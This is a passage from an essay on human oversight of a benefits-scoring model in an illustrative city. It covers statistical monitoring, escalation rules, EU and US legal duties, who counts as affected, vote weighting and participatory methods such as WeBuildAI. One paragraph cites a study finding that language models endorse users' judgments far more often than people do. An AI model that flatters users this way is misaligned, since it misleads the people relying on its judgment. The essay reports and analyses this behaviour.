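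The department also has to check applications that the model passed. If it checked only the flagged files, it could reduce wrongful flags to zero by setting the threshold so high that the model flagged nobody, and it wouldn't see the serious errors that the model missed as a result. In the city's case, there are 100 serious errors among 9,400 passed applications, so a sample of 300 would turn up about three. That is too few for a precise estimate, so the city would have to keep sampling all year. Staff would also have to choose the files at random, because a sample of suspicious-looking files would reveal little about the rest. Each check also puts some burden on an applicant who did nothing to prompt it.

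Some officials hope that monitoring can replace human reviewers. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT and security at the US Agriculture Department, thinks the department no longer has the resources to keep a human in the loop. He would let AI agents work without one if they have minimal privileges and the department continuously monitors its networks and tools. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection argued at the same event for keeping humans in the loop.

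Rojas is right that pooled monitoring takes fewer people than a careful review of every file. But he described monitoring networks and tools, which might catch an agent opening files it has no reason to open but would not flag a refusal that followed the rules and relied on a late payroll report. Even good monitoring of outcomes would have left the city's applicants unprotected for the first ten weeks, so it can't replace checking individual cases when a wrong decision leaves someone without money for rent.

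### Deciding before the alarm

Once the count reaches 27, the people who must decide whether the model has gone wrong may include those who bought it, and they will be tempted to blame bad luck and wait another month. If the department writes down in advance what it will do at 27, people can debate the response before anyone's reputation depends on it. Gaube and colleagues also recommend clear guidelines for whether and when to intervene, although they accept that overseers will sometimes have to improvise.

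The city's rules might look like this:

| What the city finds | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Payslips show that a flag was wrong | Reviewer | Pays the claim and records the cause |
| Three wrongful flags with the same cause in a month | Team leader | Warns the other reviewers; nobody refuses a claim on that ground without phoning the applicant |
| 27 wrongful flags in 380 applications from one group | Head of benefits | Hides the score for that group, has staff reopen recent refusals, and reports the fault to the developer |
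| The repair fails, or nobody can find the cause | Head of benefits | Suspends the model for everyone |

The thresholds differ because a suspension is more disruptive than a few phone calls. If the three similar cases turn out to be a coincidence, the city has made some unnecessary calls. A suspension returns 40 files a day to staff without a score, so it's reasonable to want more evidence first. No threshold should stop a manager from acting sooner, and nobody should wait for 26 more wrongful refusals when one is about to make a family lose its home.

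The department may be unable to do any of this. Besides the overseers' authority and skill, Gaube and colleagues consider whether the action is feasible at the time. A city that dismissed half its caseworkers when it bought the model cannot carry out its suspension rule, because it no longer has enough staff to work without the score.

The last step, checking the effect, is slow. If the developer repairs the model, showing that the rate has fallen from 8% back to 5%, with the same two chances as before, takes about 440 cases, or more than eleven weeks. During that time, the repaired model can score the group's applications without the reviewers seeing the results, so that nobody's payment depends on them. The city needs at least five months from the change in payroll dates to a confirmed repair, plus the time the repair takes. This delay is a strong argument for the precautions in the second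 row of the table.

### The people around the loop

A count can show that wrongful flags have risen among people with two employers, but not why. Different people may already know parts of the explanation. A caseworker has noticed odd payroll totals, the cleaning agency knows that it reported late, and an engineer at the developer knows how the model treats two payments in one month.

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people than on how well one overseer works with one machine. Banks considers relationships among the professionals who use a system, and between those professionals and both the system's developers and the people their decisions affect. The essay draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in radiology, policing, financial trading and law develops through interactions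 between people. If so, an employer can't train an overseer once and then leave them to oversee a system alone.

Banks suggests that colleagues may talk to each other less once they have an AI system, because a score looks so certain that there seems to be nothing to discuss. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models endorsed their users' judgments 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so. This is a good reason to worry about a caseworker who asks a chatbot for a second opinion, but it is weaker evidence about one who receives a risk score, because the score isn't tailored to please the caseworker.

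Professionals can help collect and patch the data and work with the model's engineers to monitor it. If a caseworker and an engineer spent an afternoon together on five wrongly flagged files, they would have a fair chance of finding the double payment, which neither is likely to find alone.

Conversation can also be faster than counting. Two caseworkers who compare notes over lunch might suspect the payroll dates within a week, and the welfare adviser with four similar clients might suspect them too. But people also see patterns in coincidences, so the department needs the ten-week count to determine whether the suspicion is right and how many people are affected.

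*Beyond Procedural Compliance* goes further and treats oversight as an ability that a whole society has to develop through schools, professional training and lifelong learning. It fairly criticises lawmakers for assuming that people can already oversee AI and giving them no way to learn. The proposal is still purely theoretical, and it would do little for people whose claims are already awaiting a decision.

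### When nobody acts on the warning

Monitoring fails most easily when a chart turns red and nobody acts. For example, the analyst who sees it can't change the threshold, and the manager who can has 30 other charts to watch. *Formalising human-in-the-loop* uses the mathematics of computation to distinguish three arrangements: trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end of a process, and closer interaction between person and machine. It finds that their safety and legal status vary greatly. When Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for hiring, they found that two people were formally responsible for oversight and that each might leave it to the other.

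Too many warnings have much the same effect as none. If the city applies its test to 20 groups every quarter, it should expect an average of one false alarm per quarter even if the model never changes, with a 64% chance of at least one. After a year of false alarms, staff will have learned to ignore them. The city could accept only a 1% risk of a false alarm in each test, but it would then need about 600 cases from the group instead of 380, and the wait would grow from ten weeks to nearly sixteen. Because people lose vigilance, it is also better for software to do the monitoring and for staff to investigate the warnings.

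More seriously, the city may be measuring the wrong thing. Across all applicants, the rise in the cleaner's group lifts wrongful flags only from 4% to 4.6%, and a manager who sees only the total could easily dismiss that. To notice the change, the department has to know who has two employers and think to count them separately. It may not have any data on applicants' ethnicity or disability, and privacy law restricts collecting it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, has loosened this restriction somewhat. It lets deployers as well as developers process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

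Even a perfect count of wrongful flags doesn't show how they affected people. An applicant who waited a week for her money may count the same in the statistics as one who lost her flat. The department will learn of the difference only if somebody asks the applicants or if complaints reach the people who read the charts.

Monitoring the system also means monitoring the staff. The department could log every click to find out whether a reviewer opens the payroll entries, but this would create a minute-by-minute record of his working day. If his manager used the log to rank caseworkers, he would soon learn to open every entry without reading it, and the log would no longer be useful evidence of review. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets already reward people for accepting a system's output quickly. A department that wants reliable records has good reason to study them by team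 and keep them out of staff appraisals.

### Monitoring duties in law

The EU will require most of this cycle from deployers of high-risk systems, which include AI for deciding who gets public benefits. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system in line with the developer's instructions. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the developer and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. They must also tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them.

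Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs that are under their control for at least six months, which is long enough for the city's ten-week test. But for a group that makes up 2% of applicants, collecting 380 cases takes nearly two years, even with pooled records. A department that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted most of the evidence by then.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* sets out a matching duty for developers. They must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Much of this data would have to come from deployers, since developers can't see what happened to the applicants.

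The European Parliament and Council moved the start of the deployers' duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They said that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. Older systems may have longer. The Act largely exempts a system that was already on the market, as long as its design does not change significantly. The FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists August 2030 as the final date for such systems if they are meant for public authorities. A city that bought its model this year might therefore have almost four years before it has to start monitoring under the Act.

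The postponement covers only part of the Act and does not include the developers' monitoring duty. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* therefore treats the duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 for certain regulated products. Its practical effect is unclear, because developers have to monitor whether their systems meet requirements that do not yet apply. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan.

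US federal agencies must already oversee some uses of AI continuously. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memorandum usually known as M-25-21, sets out this duty for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. An official must sign to accept the risk of each such use, and the agency must then keep checking for harm and for changes in the system, its data or its setting. It must also offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. The agency must stop any use that doesn't meet these requirements, unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver.

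Agencies' compliance by the 3 April 2026 deadline was uneven, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, and retired or pulled back four others. NASA kept its single high-impact use although it had not finished the monitoring protocols. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses as not high-impact, which freed them from the rules. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither published an updated inventory nor answered the reporter's questions. The Small Business Administration had found no high-impact uses, and FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that its inspector general has since called for better classification and a governance board. These inventories mostly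 show whether an agency completed the paperwork, and are poor evidence of whether anyone would notice a rise from 5% to 8%.

The memorandum was still in use in late August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central human resources agency, told other agencies how to apply it to hiring. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM generally doesn't consider AI that helps evaluate applicants high-impact if an official independently reviews the supporting data and reasoning before adopting the result. The hiring agency then doesn't have to test the tool beforehand or monitor it for harm. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool can strongly influence a hiring decision and still be exempt from the safeguards.

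Under Vought's memorandum, AI can count as high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, and OPM says it relies on the quality of the official's review, not merely on a person being present. But an agency can't know how good those reviews are without checking a sample of them against the facts, and that check is part of the monitoring that the agency doesn't have to do under OPM's reading.

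## Who counts as affected and who speaks for them

A department can count wrongful flags without consulting anyone it has flagged, but it has to ask people to learn what a late payment does to a household, or how many late payments applicants would accept in exchange for catching an error. It must first decide whom to ask. The usual starting point is the all-affected principle, that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to Justinian's Roman law code and its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. He also recognized how far it could extend, and quoted a Latin American friend who said, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because the results mattered so much to them.

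### Why the list depends on the decision

A vote can't settle who may vote, because somebody must already have decided who takes part in it. Arrhenius describes the resulting endless regress in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*. The all-affected principle seems to stop the regress by appealing to who will bear the consequences, a fact that exists before any vote.

The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that this fact is often unavailable, because the decision itself determines whom it affects. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) gives an example in which one option would change only A's situation and the other only B's. A rule that admits only those actually affected would admit A if the first option won and B if the second did. In the invented city, suppose the department can afford to phone every flagged applicant who has two employers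 or to translate its refusal letters, but not both. The first would help the cleaner, and the second would help a man who can't read his letter. The department can't know which of them its choice affects until it has chosen, and by then it is too late to consult either.

Goodin proposed including everyone whom any of the options could affect. That covers both the cleaner and the man with the letter, but also many other people, because the same money could have gone to a school or to another country. Goodin accepted that, in principle, "virtually everyone" should have a vote on "virtually everything". He agreed that this was impractical and suggested looking for arrangements that come close to it. Lagerspetz replies that including virtually everyone makes the principle useless for drawing boundaries, which is what people wanted it for. The largest workable group is not always the next best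 either, since the reasons against a worldwide vote on a local matter may also count against a national one.

Including too many people can also do harm. Lagerspetz imagines a vote among 1,000 people affected by a decision and a million who are not. The million's votes would cancel out if cast at random, which is why Goodin thought including them harmless, but people also vote from prejudice or from mistaken ideas about their own interests. If this splits the million only 50.1% to 49.9%, the majority's margin is 2,000 votes, enough to defeat the 1,000 even if they are unanimous. In a city where many residents believe that claimants cheat, a referendum on the flagging threshold could easily be decided by people it doesn't affect.

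*The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice* (Warren, 2017) limits the principle to essential interests, meaning people's ability to govern and develop their own lives, and gives people a stronger claim to inclusion the more a decision affects those interests. This excludes people who merely disapprove of claimants. It also keeps the list of affected people manageable, although someone still has to judge which interests are essential and which options to consider. The choice of options matters because a department that asks only where to set the threshold will invite different people than one that asks whether to score claims at all.

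In practice, the organisation that owns the project usually decides who counts as affected. In *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*, Jauhar, Parthasarathy and colleagues recommend four criteria for identifying stakeholders: power, legitimacy, urgency and the harm a person could suffer. Under the scheme they adopt, anyone who meets two of the four is an important stakeholder, so a senior official who stands to lose nothing qualifies through power and legitimacy. They acknowledge that the classifications are subjective and suggest that legislation could define who qualifies. Without such a law, the city could at least publish its list and its reasons before each major decision, let people who are missing from the list object, and revise it whenever the options change.

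### How much say each person should have

Listing the people affected by a decision leaves open how much influence each should have. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose that power should be proportional to people's stakes in the decision. They treat equal votes as a special case for when stakes are roughly equal, as in a general election. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, illustrate the difference with three people and three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different person, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail under equal votes but pass when votes are weighted by stakes, so each person gets what matters most to them.

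Suppose the city has 200,000 adult residents, of whom 10,000 apply for benefits in a year (all figures are illustrative). A lower flagging threshold would save the other 190,000 a little money and expose the applicants to more delays. If everyone votes according to their own interests, the applicants lose by 190,000 to 10,000. They win by 300,000 to 190,000 if the city gives each applicant 30 times the weight of another resident, but lose by 190,000 to 150,000 if it gives them 15 times the weight. The break-even weight is 19, so whoever sets the weights by estimating each group's stake also decides the result.

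Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer a formula for the weights. When the choice is between options *x* and *y*, person *i* gets a vote of weight

w<sub>i</sub> = |f(I<sub>i</sub>(x)) − f(I<sub>i</sub>(y))|

Here I<sub>i</sub> measures how well the person's interests fare under an option, and *f* is a concave function, so the same gain counts for more if the person is badly off. If everybody votes for the option that serves them better, the weighted votes for *x* minus those for *y* equal the total of *f* under *x* minus its total under *y*. The weighted majority therefore picks the option with the higher total. But a city that knew all these numbers could work out the winner without holding a vote.

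Weighting by stakes might also favour the rich. A landlord with 50 tenants on benefits could lose 50 late rents, far more money than any one tenant could lose. Goodin and Tanasoca would avoid this by giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. The cleaner would then have to use much of hers on the benefits system and would have less left for schools or buses. Angell and Huseby reject this approach and weight each decision separately. They reply that a larger sum of money isn't necessarily a stronger interest, and that a gain in control over one's life matters more to people who have little. On that view, one tenant's home could outweigh much of the landlord's rental income.

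Cities are unlikely to calculate such weights, but the theory still helps to compare different groups' stakes in the model. Each taxpayer has a small but real stake, which elected councillors already represent. If the national government pays part of the bill, taxpayers elsewhere have some stake too. Arrhenius makes the same point about people in the far north of Sweden, who should have little say in how Stockholm runs its buses unless their taxes subsidise the service.

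Caseworkers stand to lose time, good standing with their managers and perhaps their jobs, and they can elect representatives to defend those interests. They also know things about the files that nobody else does, which is a reason to listen to them but not to give them extra votes under a rule based on stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey explicitly reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes.

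People who never apply are the hardest group to include. A neighbour who hears about the cleaner's refusal and decides not to apply may lose more than an applicant whose money comes a month late. Any weighting by stakes should therefore give her a strong voice. But she has no file, so the department can't invite her or count others like her. An advice centre or a food bank has a better chance of finding her.

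In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini doubts that being affected by a decision gives anyone a right to decide. Candidates for a university post have a great deal at stake, but it would be absurd to put them on the hiring committee. She thinks being affected is a better guide, though not always a reliable one, to whose interests the decision makers should consider. In her view, who should decide depends on the purpose of the practice and the circumstances.

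This is a good reason not to let the cleaner rule on her own claim. It is a weaker reason to deny claimants a share in setting the threshold, which is a general rule about how to divide errors between honest applicants and the public budget. Valentini's test may support including them, because a benefits office exists to pay people what they are entitled to, and claimants know about faults that its records don't show.

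### People who cannot decline the system

When a cleaner claims help with her rent, a caseworker uses a model to score her claim. The cleaner never sees the model and can avoid it only by giving up on the help, whereas someone who dislikes a budgeting app can delete it. A developer that tests the model on users will hear about slow screens and confusing scores from people whose own rent doesn't depend on those scores. Jauhar and colleagues note that users and affected persons often don't overlap, so some researchers now treat affected persons as a separate category.

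In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticises research on human oversight for concentrating on the professional who operates the system. Ji argues that a caseworker's sound judgement is not enough, because the person judged must also have room to understand, question and reshape the decision. A reviewer with plenty of time, information and authority could exercise sound judgement without giving that person any such room.

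Ji's paper is a philosophical argument without empirical tests, mostly about people who turn to AI for guidance on careers and other life choices. One of its distinctions fits the city well. Ji borrows the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit for facing a momentous choice as one's own, rather than drifting into a future through inertia or procedure. Ji points out that applying, complying or failing to appeal can look from the outside like a meaningful choice. The cleaner applied because her rent was due, and she may fail to appeal because the letter didn't identify the disputed figure. The department might mistake 10,000 applications for 10,000 people's acceptance of the model, and the lack of an appeal for a sign that the applicant thought the refusal fair.

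Ji similarly criticizes research on recourse, which studies what a person could change to get a better result from an algorithm, for usually taking the system's target as given. The cleaner might learn that the model wouldn't have flagged her if the payroll records had shown one month's wages, but that wouldn't help her, because she can't make the agency report on time. She would gain more from a chance to ask why the department treats a payroll total as proof of income.

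### Four ways to choose participants

Organisers can invite everyone, draw names at random, ask organisations to nominate people, or rely on professionals who already deal with complaints. Each method misses some people, and participants answer to different bodies.

| Method | Whom it tends to miss | To whom participants answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open invitation | People who work shifts, care for children, never see the notice, or fear drawing attention to their claim | Nobody but themselves |
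| Random selection from all residents | Members of small groups, and anyone missing from the address list | Nobody but themselves |
| Nomination by organisations | People who belong to no organisation, or whose problem isn't a priority for theirs | The members, if they elect the leaders; otherwise the board or the funders |
| Professional intermediaries, such as ombudsmen | People who never complain | The body that appoints them, often the city council |

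Open invitations tend to attract wealthier and better-educated residents, as Fung observed of public meetings. Paying people for their time would help some of the others attend, but it wouldn't reassure an applicant afraid to criticise the office deciding her claim.

Random selection corrects for the bias of relying on volunteers, at least if most of those selected agree to come, but it does little to ensure that a small group is represented. If 4% of residents receive benefits, a random panel of 15 will include 0.6 recipients on average. The chance that it includes none is 0.96<sup>15</sup>, or about 54%, and the chance that it includes two or more is only 12%. The city would need a panel of 74 to have a 95% chance of including at least one recipient. A panel of 15 could closely match the population in age, sex and district and still discuss benefits without including anyone who receives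 them.

The city could improve these odds by reserving five of the 15 seats and filling them at random from everyone who applied in the past year. It shouldn't draw them from current recipients, because that would leave out people the city wrongly refused, such as the cleaner. A fifth of applicants have more than one employer, so the five seats give a 67% chance of including at least one person in her position, compared with 14% on a fully random panel.

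Reserved seats don't reach people who were too discouraged to apply, so the city might recruit one or two of them through an advice centre. The five applicants can still lose every vote ten to five. Five seats are enough to get the payroll problem onto the agenda, but whether the panel acts on it depends on the voting rule and the other ten members.

Someone drawn by lot can describe her own experience, but other claimants didn't choose her and can't replace her. A claimants' union whose members elect its delegates is more accountable to them, but people with an unusual problem may never have joined. Amsterdam's Participation Council seats both benefit recipients and advocates.

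Intermediaries have skills that most claimants lack. de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) chose them as participants for *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, a study of a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city assess welfare claims. They reasoned that people can recognise an injustice without technical or legal knowledge but often need it to prove the injustice. The eight participants were four municipal employees, two members of the municipal ombudsman's staff and two people from civil society organisations. In separate workshops, six of them annotated a map of the system and its safeguards.

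The groups noticed different things. The municipal employees filled in the chain of political responsibility, and the civil society staff added complaint routes that the city's public description had left out. One of the ombudsman's staff suggested a check against official records might fail because the data were out of date, which is close to what happened to the cleaner. Another said the map took the system's point of view, whereas their own work was about "the human interest".

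The study is encouraging evidence that outsiders with experience of complaints can anticipate faults, but it is very small. Nobody took part as a benefit applicant, so it can't show what the intermediaries missed. Dutch municipal ombudsmen also report to the city council, which gives them a mandate to supervise the administration. This mandate makes officials cooperate with them, but claimants can't dismiss an ombudsman who neglects their concerns. Civil society groups have no formal authority over the city, and claimants may have no control over them either.

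### Language models as stand-ins

All four methods take time, but a language model can produce a thousand opinions in an afternoon. One proposal is to describe a person to the model, for example a cleaner with two employers and a late payroll report, and ask what she would think of a lower threshold. The city could then hold a panel with as many simulated recipients as it liked.

A model that predicts residents' answers could score well overall and still fail for small groups. Suppose the city asks 1,000 residents a yes-or-no question and compares their answers with the model's predictions. The model correctly predicts 95% of the answers from the 960 residents who receive no benefits, but only half of those from the 40 who do, which is no better than chance. It still gets 932 answers right, or 93%. To find the failure, the city has to report the recipients' results separately, and 40 people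 are too few for a precise estimate. It would have to survey many more recipients, whose answers the model was supposed to replace, and do so again whenever the model or the benefit rules changed. It has almost no real answers to compare with the model's predictions for people who never apply for benefits.

Even a perfect prediction would address only the question that the department chose to ask. In Arnstein's Denver case, a perfect forecast of attendance at the planned consumer classes would not have shown the planners that residents needed credit instead. People also change their minds when they hear one another's reasons, and they can refuse to choose between two bad options. A model might imitate this too, but the department would control the model, write its instructions and decide when to stop, and could run the panel again if it disliked the result.

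Lagerspetz discusses a similar problem with future generations. Somebody can speak for the unborn, and this may lead to better decisions, but it isn't participation, because they can't authorise their representative. There is no alternative for the unborn, but the department has the cleaner's phone number and can ask her directly.

Simulated applicants may still have modest uses, such as finding confusing sentences in a draft refusal letter before real applicants test it. They don't meet Mushkani's definition of participation, because they give no real person any influence over the system. If the department follows a simulated panel's advice, the cleaner may get a better rule, but she still has no way to object to the next one.

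## Setting aims, error limits and rules with affected people

Once the city has a panel that includes real claimants, it has to decide what to ask them. Few claimants will want to choose between statistical methods, so somebody has to separate the questions about values from the technical ones.

### Sorting the decisions

Most decisions about the city's scoring model contain some of each.

| Decision | Question of value | Technical question |
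|---|---|---|
| Whether to use a model | Is it acceptable to rank claimants by suspicion at all? | Does the model find more errors than staff would in the same hours? |
| What to aim at | Should the city look for people it underpays as well as people it overpays? | Which records predict each kind of mistake? |
| Which errors are worse | How many needless investigations is one discovered error worth? | How many of each does a given threshold produce? |
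| When to stop | How much harm is too much? | How many cases does it take to be sure? |

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) explains why expertise can't settle what counts as fair. Engineers can build fairness into a formula only after someone has defined it, several definitions can't all be satisfied at once, and communities disagree about which one is right. In Boston, policymakers and developers designed software to set school start times that would reduce racial disparities, but they overlooked other things that mattered to the people affected. The city dropped the plan after a public backlash.

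An engineer can easily set the model's aim by accident. The city's serious errors include people claiming too little, but if past investigators looked only for overpayments, their files contain few examples of underclaiming. An engineer who trains the model on those files because they are the most complete has in effect decided that the city will look only for people who got too much.

People can also answer the first question in the table, whether to use a system at all. *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities* (Fontes and Jansen, 2025) reports on a survey of 331 people and workshops with 30 in Amsterdam. Between 94% and 96% of respondents accepted air-quality sensors in public spaces. Workshop participants rejected sensors in private or semi-private spaces whatever the benefit, and also rejected predictive systems for law enforcement. These limits don't bind the city, however,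 and Fontes and Jansen note that Amsterdam has often involved residents late and mainly to consult them or to legitimise a policy.

A department can keep a decision away from the panel by calling it technical. The panel should therefore see the whole list of decisions and be able to challenge how the department has classified them.

### Nine needless investigations for each extra error

Suppose the city is considering a cheaper but less accurate model than its current one, and must choose between two thresholds (all figures are illustrative).

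| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Applications flagged, out of 10,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Serious errors found, out of 300 | 180 | 120 |
| Serious errors missed | 120 | 180 |
| Needless investigations | 820 | 280 |

The low threshold finds 60 more errors and causes 540 more needless investigations, or nine for each extra error.

Accuracy figures don't show whether that is acceptable, because they count a missed error and a needless investigation as equally bad, which is already a value judgement. The high threshold classifies 95.4% of applications correctly and the low one 90.6%, but a model that flagged nobody would classify 97% correctly.

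To make the judgement openly, let *M* be the harm of missing an error and *N* the harm of a needless investigation. The low threshold is better if

60 × M > 540 × N, or M > 9 × N

The developer can estimate how many people a system would investigate needlessly for each error it catches. If that number is nine, only people can decide whether missing one error is worse than investigating nine people for nothing, and they may reasonably disagree.

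Putting the harms in money makes the question more concrete, but the panel still has to make a judgment. Suppose each of the 60 extra errors caught would have cost the city €1,200, and each investigation takes €50 of staff time. The low threshold saves €72,000 and requires 600 more investigations, which cost €30,000. The city gains €42,000, or about €78 for each of the 540 people it investigates needlessly. The panel can then discuss whether it is right to make someone wait for her rent money to save the city about €78.

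How the 540 people are distributed across groups also matters, because a panel might accept the total but reject an uneven split. If half of them are among the 2,000 applicants with more than one employer, the low threshold adds a needless investigation for 13.5% of that group and 3.4% of everyone else.

A claimant on the panel might first ask why the city has to withhold payment during an investigation. If it paid on time and checked afterwards, a needless investigation would only require a phone call and some payslips from the applicant, and the low threshold might be tolerable. The city would then sometimes have to recover money from people who had already spent it. The option of paying first never comes up if the department only asks people to choose between two thresholds. Robertson and Salehi raise the same objection in the title of their study of assigning students to schools, "What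 If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?", which Yokota and Nakao (2025) cite in *Stakeholder Participation in AI Auditing*.

### WeBuildAI and the vote by models

Lee and colleagues let people build the rule themselves. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers deliver surplus food from shops and other donors to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Staff chose the recipient of each donation by hand, and one person might place more than 100 donations on a busy day. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to spread the food more fairly, but sending it to the neediest places could mean longer drives for volunteers.

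Over a year, 23 participants took part: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple) and six donors. In the first session, each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should get a donation. The descriptions gave details such as the travel time, the poverty rate of the neighbourhood and the number of weeks since the last delivery. From the answers, the researchers estimated how much weight participant *i* placed on each detail, which gave a score for any recipient *x*:

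μ<sub>i</sub>(x) = β<sub>i</sub> · x

Here *x* is the list of details, β<sub>i</sub> is the participant's list of weights, and the dot means multiplying each detail by its weight and adding up the results. The method assumes that people usually choose the recipient with the higher score but sometimes deviate at random.

In a second session, participants wrote a scoring rule by hand. They then answered 50 new questions, saw how well their rule and the model trained on their earlier answers predicted their responses, and chose the one that represented them better. Of the 15 who reached this step, ten chose the trained model and five chose their own rule. One of the five ran a shelter and food pantry. His rule predicted only 76% of his answers, compared with 90% for the trained model, but he kept it because he believed policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case decisions.

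For every donation, each participant's model ranks all the possible recipients. The Borda voting rule then combines the rankings. If there are *m* recipients, the one in place *k* of a ranking gets *m* − *k* points. A staff member sees the twelve recipients with the most points in total and makes the final choice.

For example, three people's models might each rank three possible recipients, with two points for first place, one for second and none for third.

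| | Shelter nearby | Pantry across town | Pantry in the poorest district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff member | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pantry worker | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Volunteer | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total with equal votes | 2 | 3 | **4** |
| Total with the charity's weights | **92** | 89 | 86 |

With equal votes, the food goes to the poorest district. The last row uses the weights that the charity's participants preferred on average: 46 for staff, 24 for recipient organisations and 19 for volunteers. Donors got 11 but are left out of the example. These weights reverse the order, so the food goes to the nearby shelter.

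All but one participant thought a group's voting weight should depend on its role, and most gave staff the largest share because staff knew the whole operation. Members of each group split its votes equally, so each staff member had about five times the voting power of each person from a recipient organisation. In a benefits office, the same reasoning would let caseworkers and managers outvote claimants on how many claimants to investigate, although the claimants have more at stake.

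Lee and colleagues tested the finished system on 1,760 donations that the charity had placed in 2018. Under the staff's decisions, the half of the organisations that received least got about 5% of the donations. With the participants' models, they would have got about 20%. The median poverty rate in the recipients' neighbourhoods would have risen from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median trip would have fallen from 6.15 miles to 5.5, so in this test a fairer distribution did not require longer trips.

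This shows that people with no programming background can build a workable rule. The study didn't compare their rule with one that the staff or researchers could have written quickly, so it doesn't show whether participation made the rule better. Choosing recipients at random would have spread the donations even more evenly, though it would not have favoured poorer areas. The test also used past records, so no volunteer had to accept the new trips.

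Participants said the process made them trust the algorithm and the charity more. One volunteer, however, trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. That was useful for her to know, and she could hardly have learned it from a consultation in which the staff only listened. The people who eat the food had no models of their own. Pantry staff spoke for them because the charity lacked their contact details and Lee and colleagues reasoned that these recipients knew little about how deliveries worked.

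### When people change their minds

A participant's model keeps voting the same way until somebody retrains it, even if the participant has changed her mind. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested how often people might change their minds. They asked participants in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the questions. Individuals almost always repeated their answers when nearly everyone agreed on the patient, but on controversial pairs they departed from their usual answer about 10–18% of the time.

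Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found similar rates of 6% to 20% among 404 people. Some participants considered fewer factors as the sessions went on, while others' answers seemed to vary at random. Models trained on the least consistent participants predicted those participants' answers less accurately, and became less accurate over time.

Random changes of mind matter less in a large vote than these figures suggest. If 60 people out of 100 favour one patient and everyone gives the opposite answer 15% of the time, that patient still gets 57 votes on average. In the food charity, though, three staff members held 46% of the votes, so one person's random changes could have a large effect on the result. Boerstler and colleagues studied individuals and did not test whether group decisions were stable. A list of choices also doesn't record why people changed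 their minds. If they had a good reason, such as learning what dialysis is like, the changes may all go in the same direction and won't cancel out.

In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), 20 Americans explained how they would allocate kidneys. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their answers, some of whom said more information about the patients might change them. Ten used cut-offs or other rules that a simple weighted sum doesn't capture, such as ignoring a difference until it is large enough to matter. Most wanted AI used cautiously and with substantial human oversight.

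Answers about imaginary cases can also depend on how the question is asked. When one of the food charity's staff compared pairs of recipients, she paid most attention to travel time because the comparisons reminded her of her daily work. When she wrote a rule by hand, she favoured poor neighbourhoods. She eventually chose the model with travel time, but a researcher who used only one method would have missed that she was torn. The kidney studies recruited members of the public online, so their results may not apply to people with kidney disease.

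A vote by models is most useful for many small, similar allocations, with a person available to catch unusual cases. The city needs only one threshold, so it can show its panel the figures and let the members debate them. Whichever method it uses, the city should state how much influence each group has, because minority views can otherwise disappear unnoticed, as Yokota and Nakao warn.

### Kidney allocation in the United States

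The best-documented case of setting such rules in public is US kidney allocation, where the process has lasted more than twenty years. About 100,000 Americans are waiting for a transplant, most of them for a kidney, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026). When a deceased donor's kidney becomes available, a national computer system ranks the possible recipients. It uses a published formula rather than a trained model, so people can see the rules they are debating.

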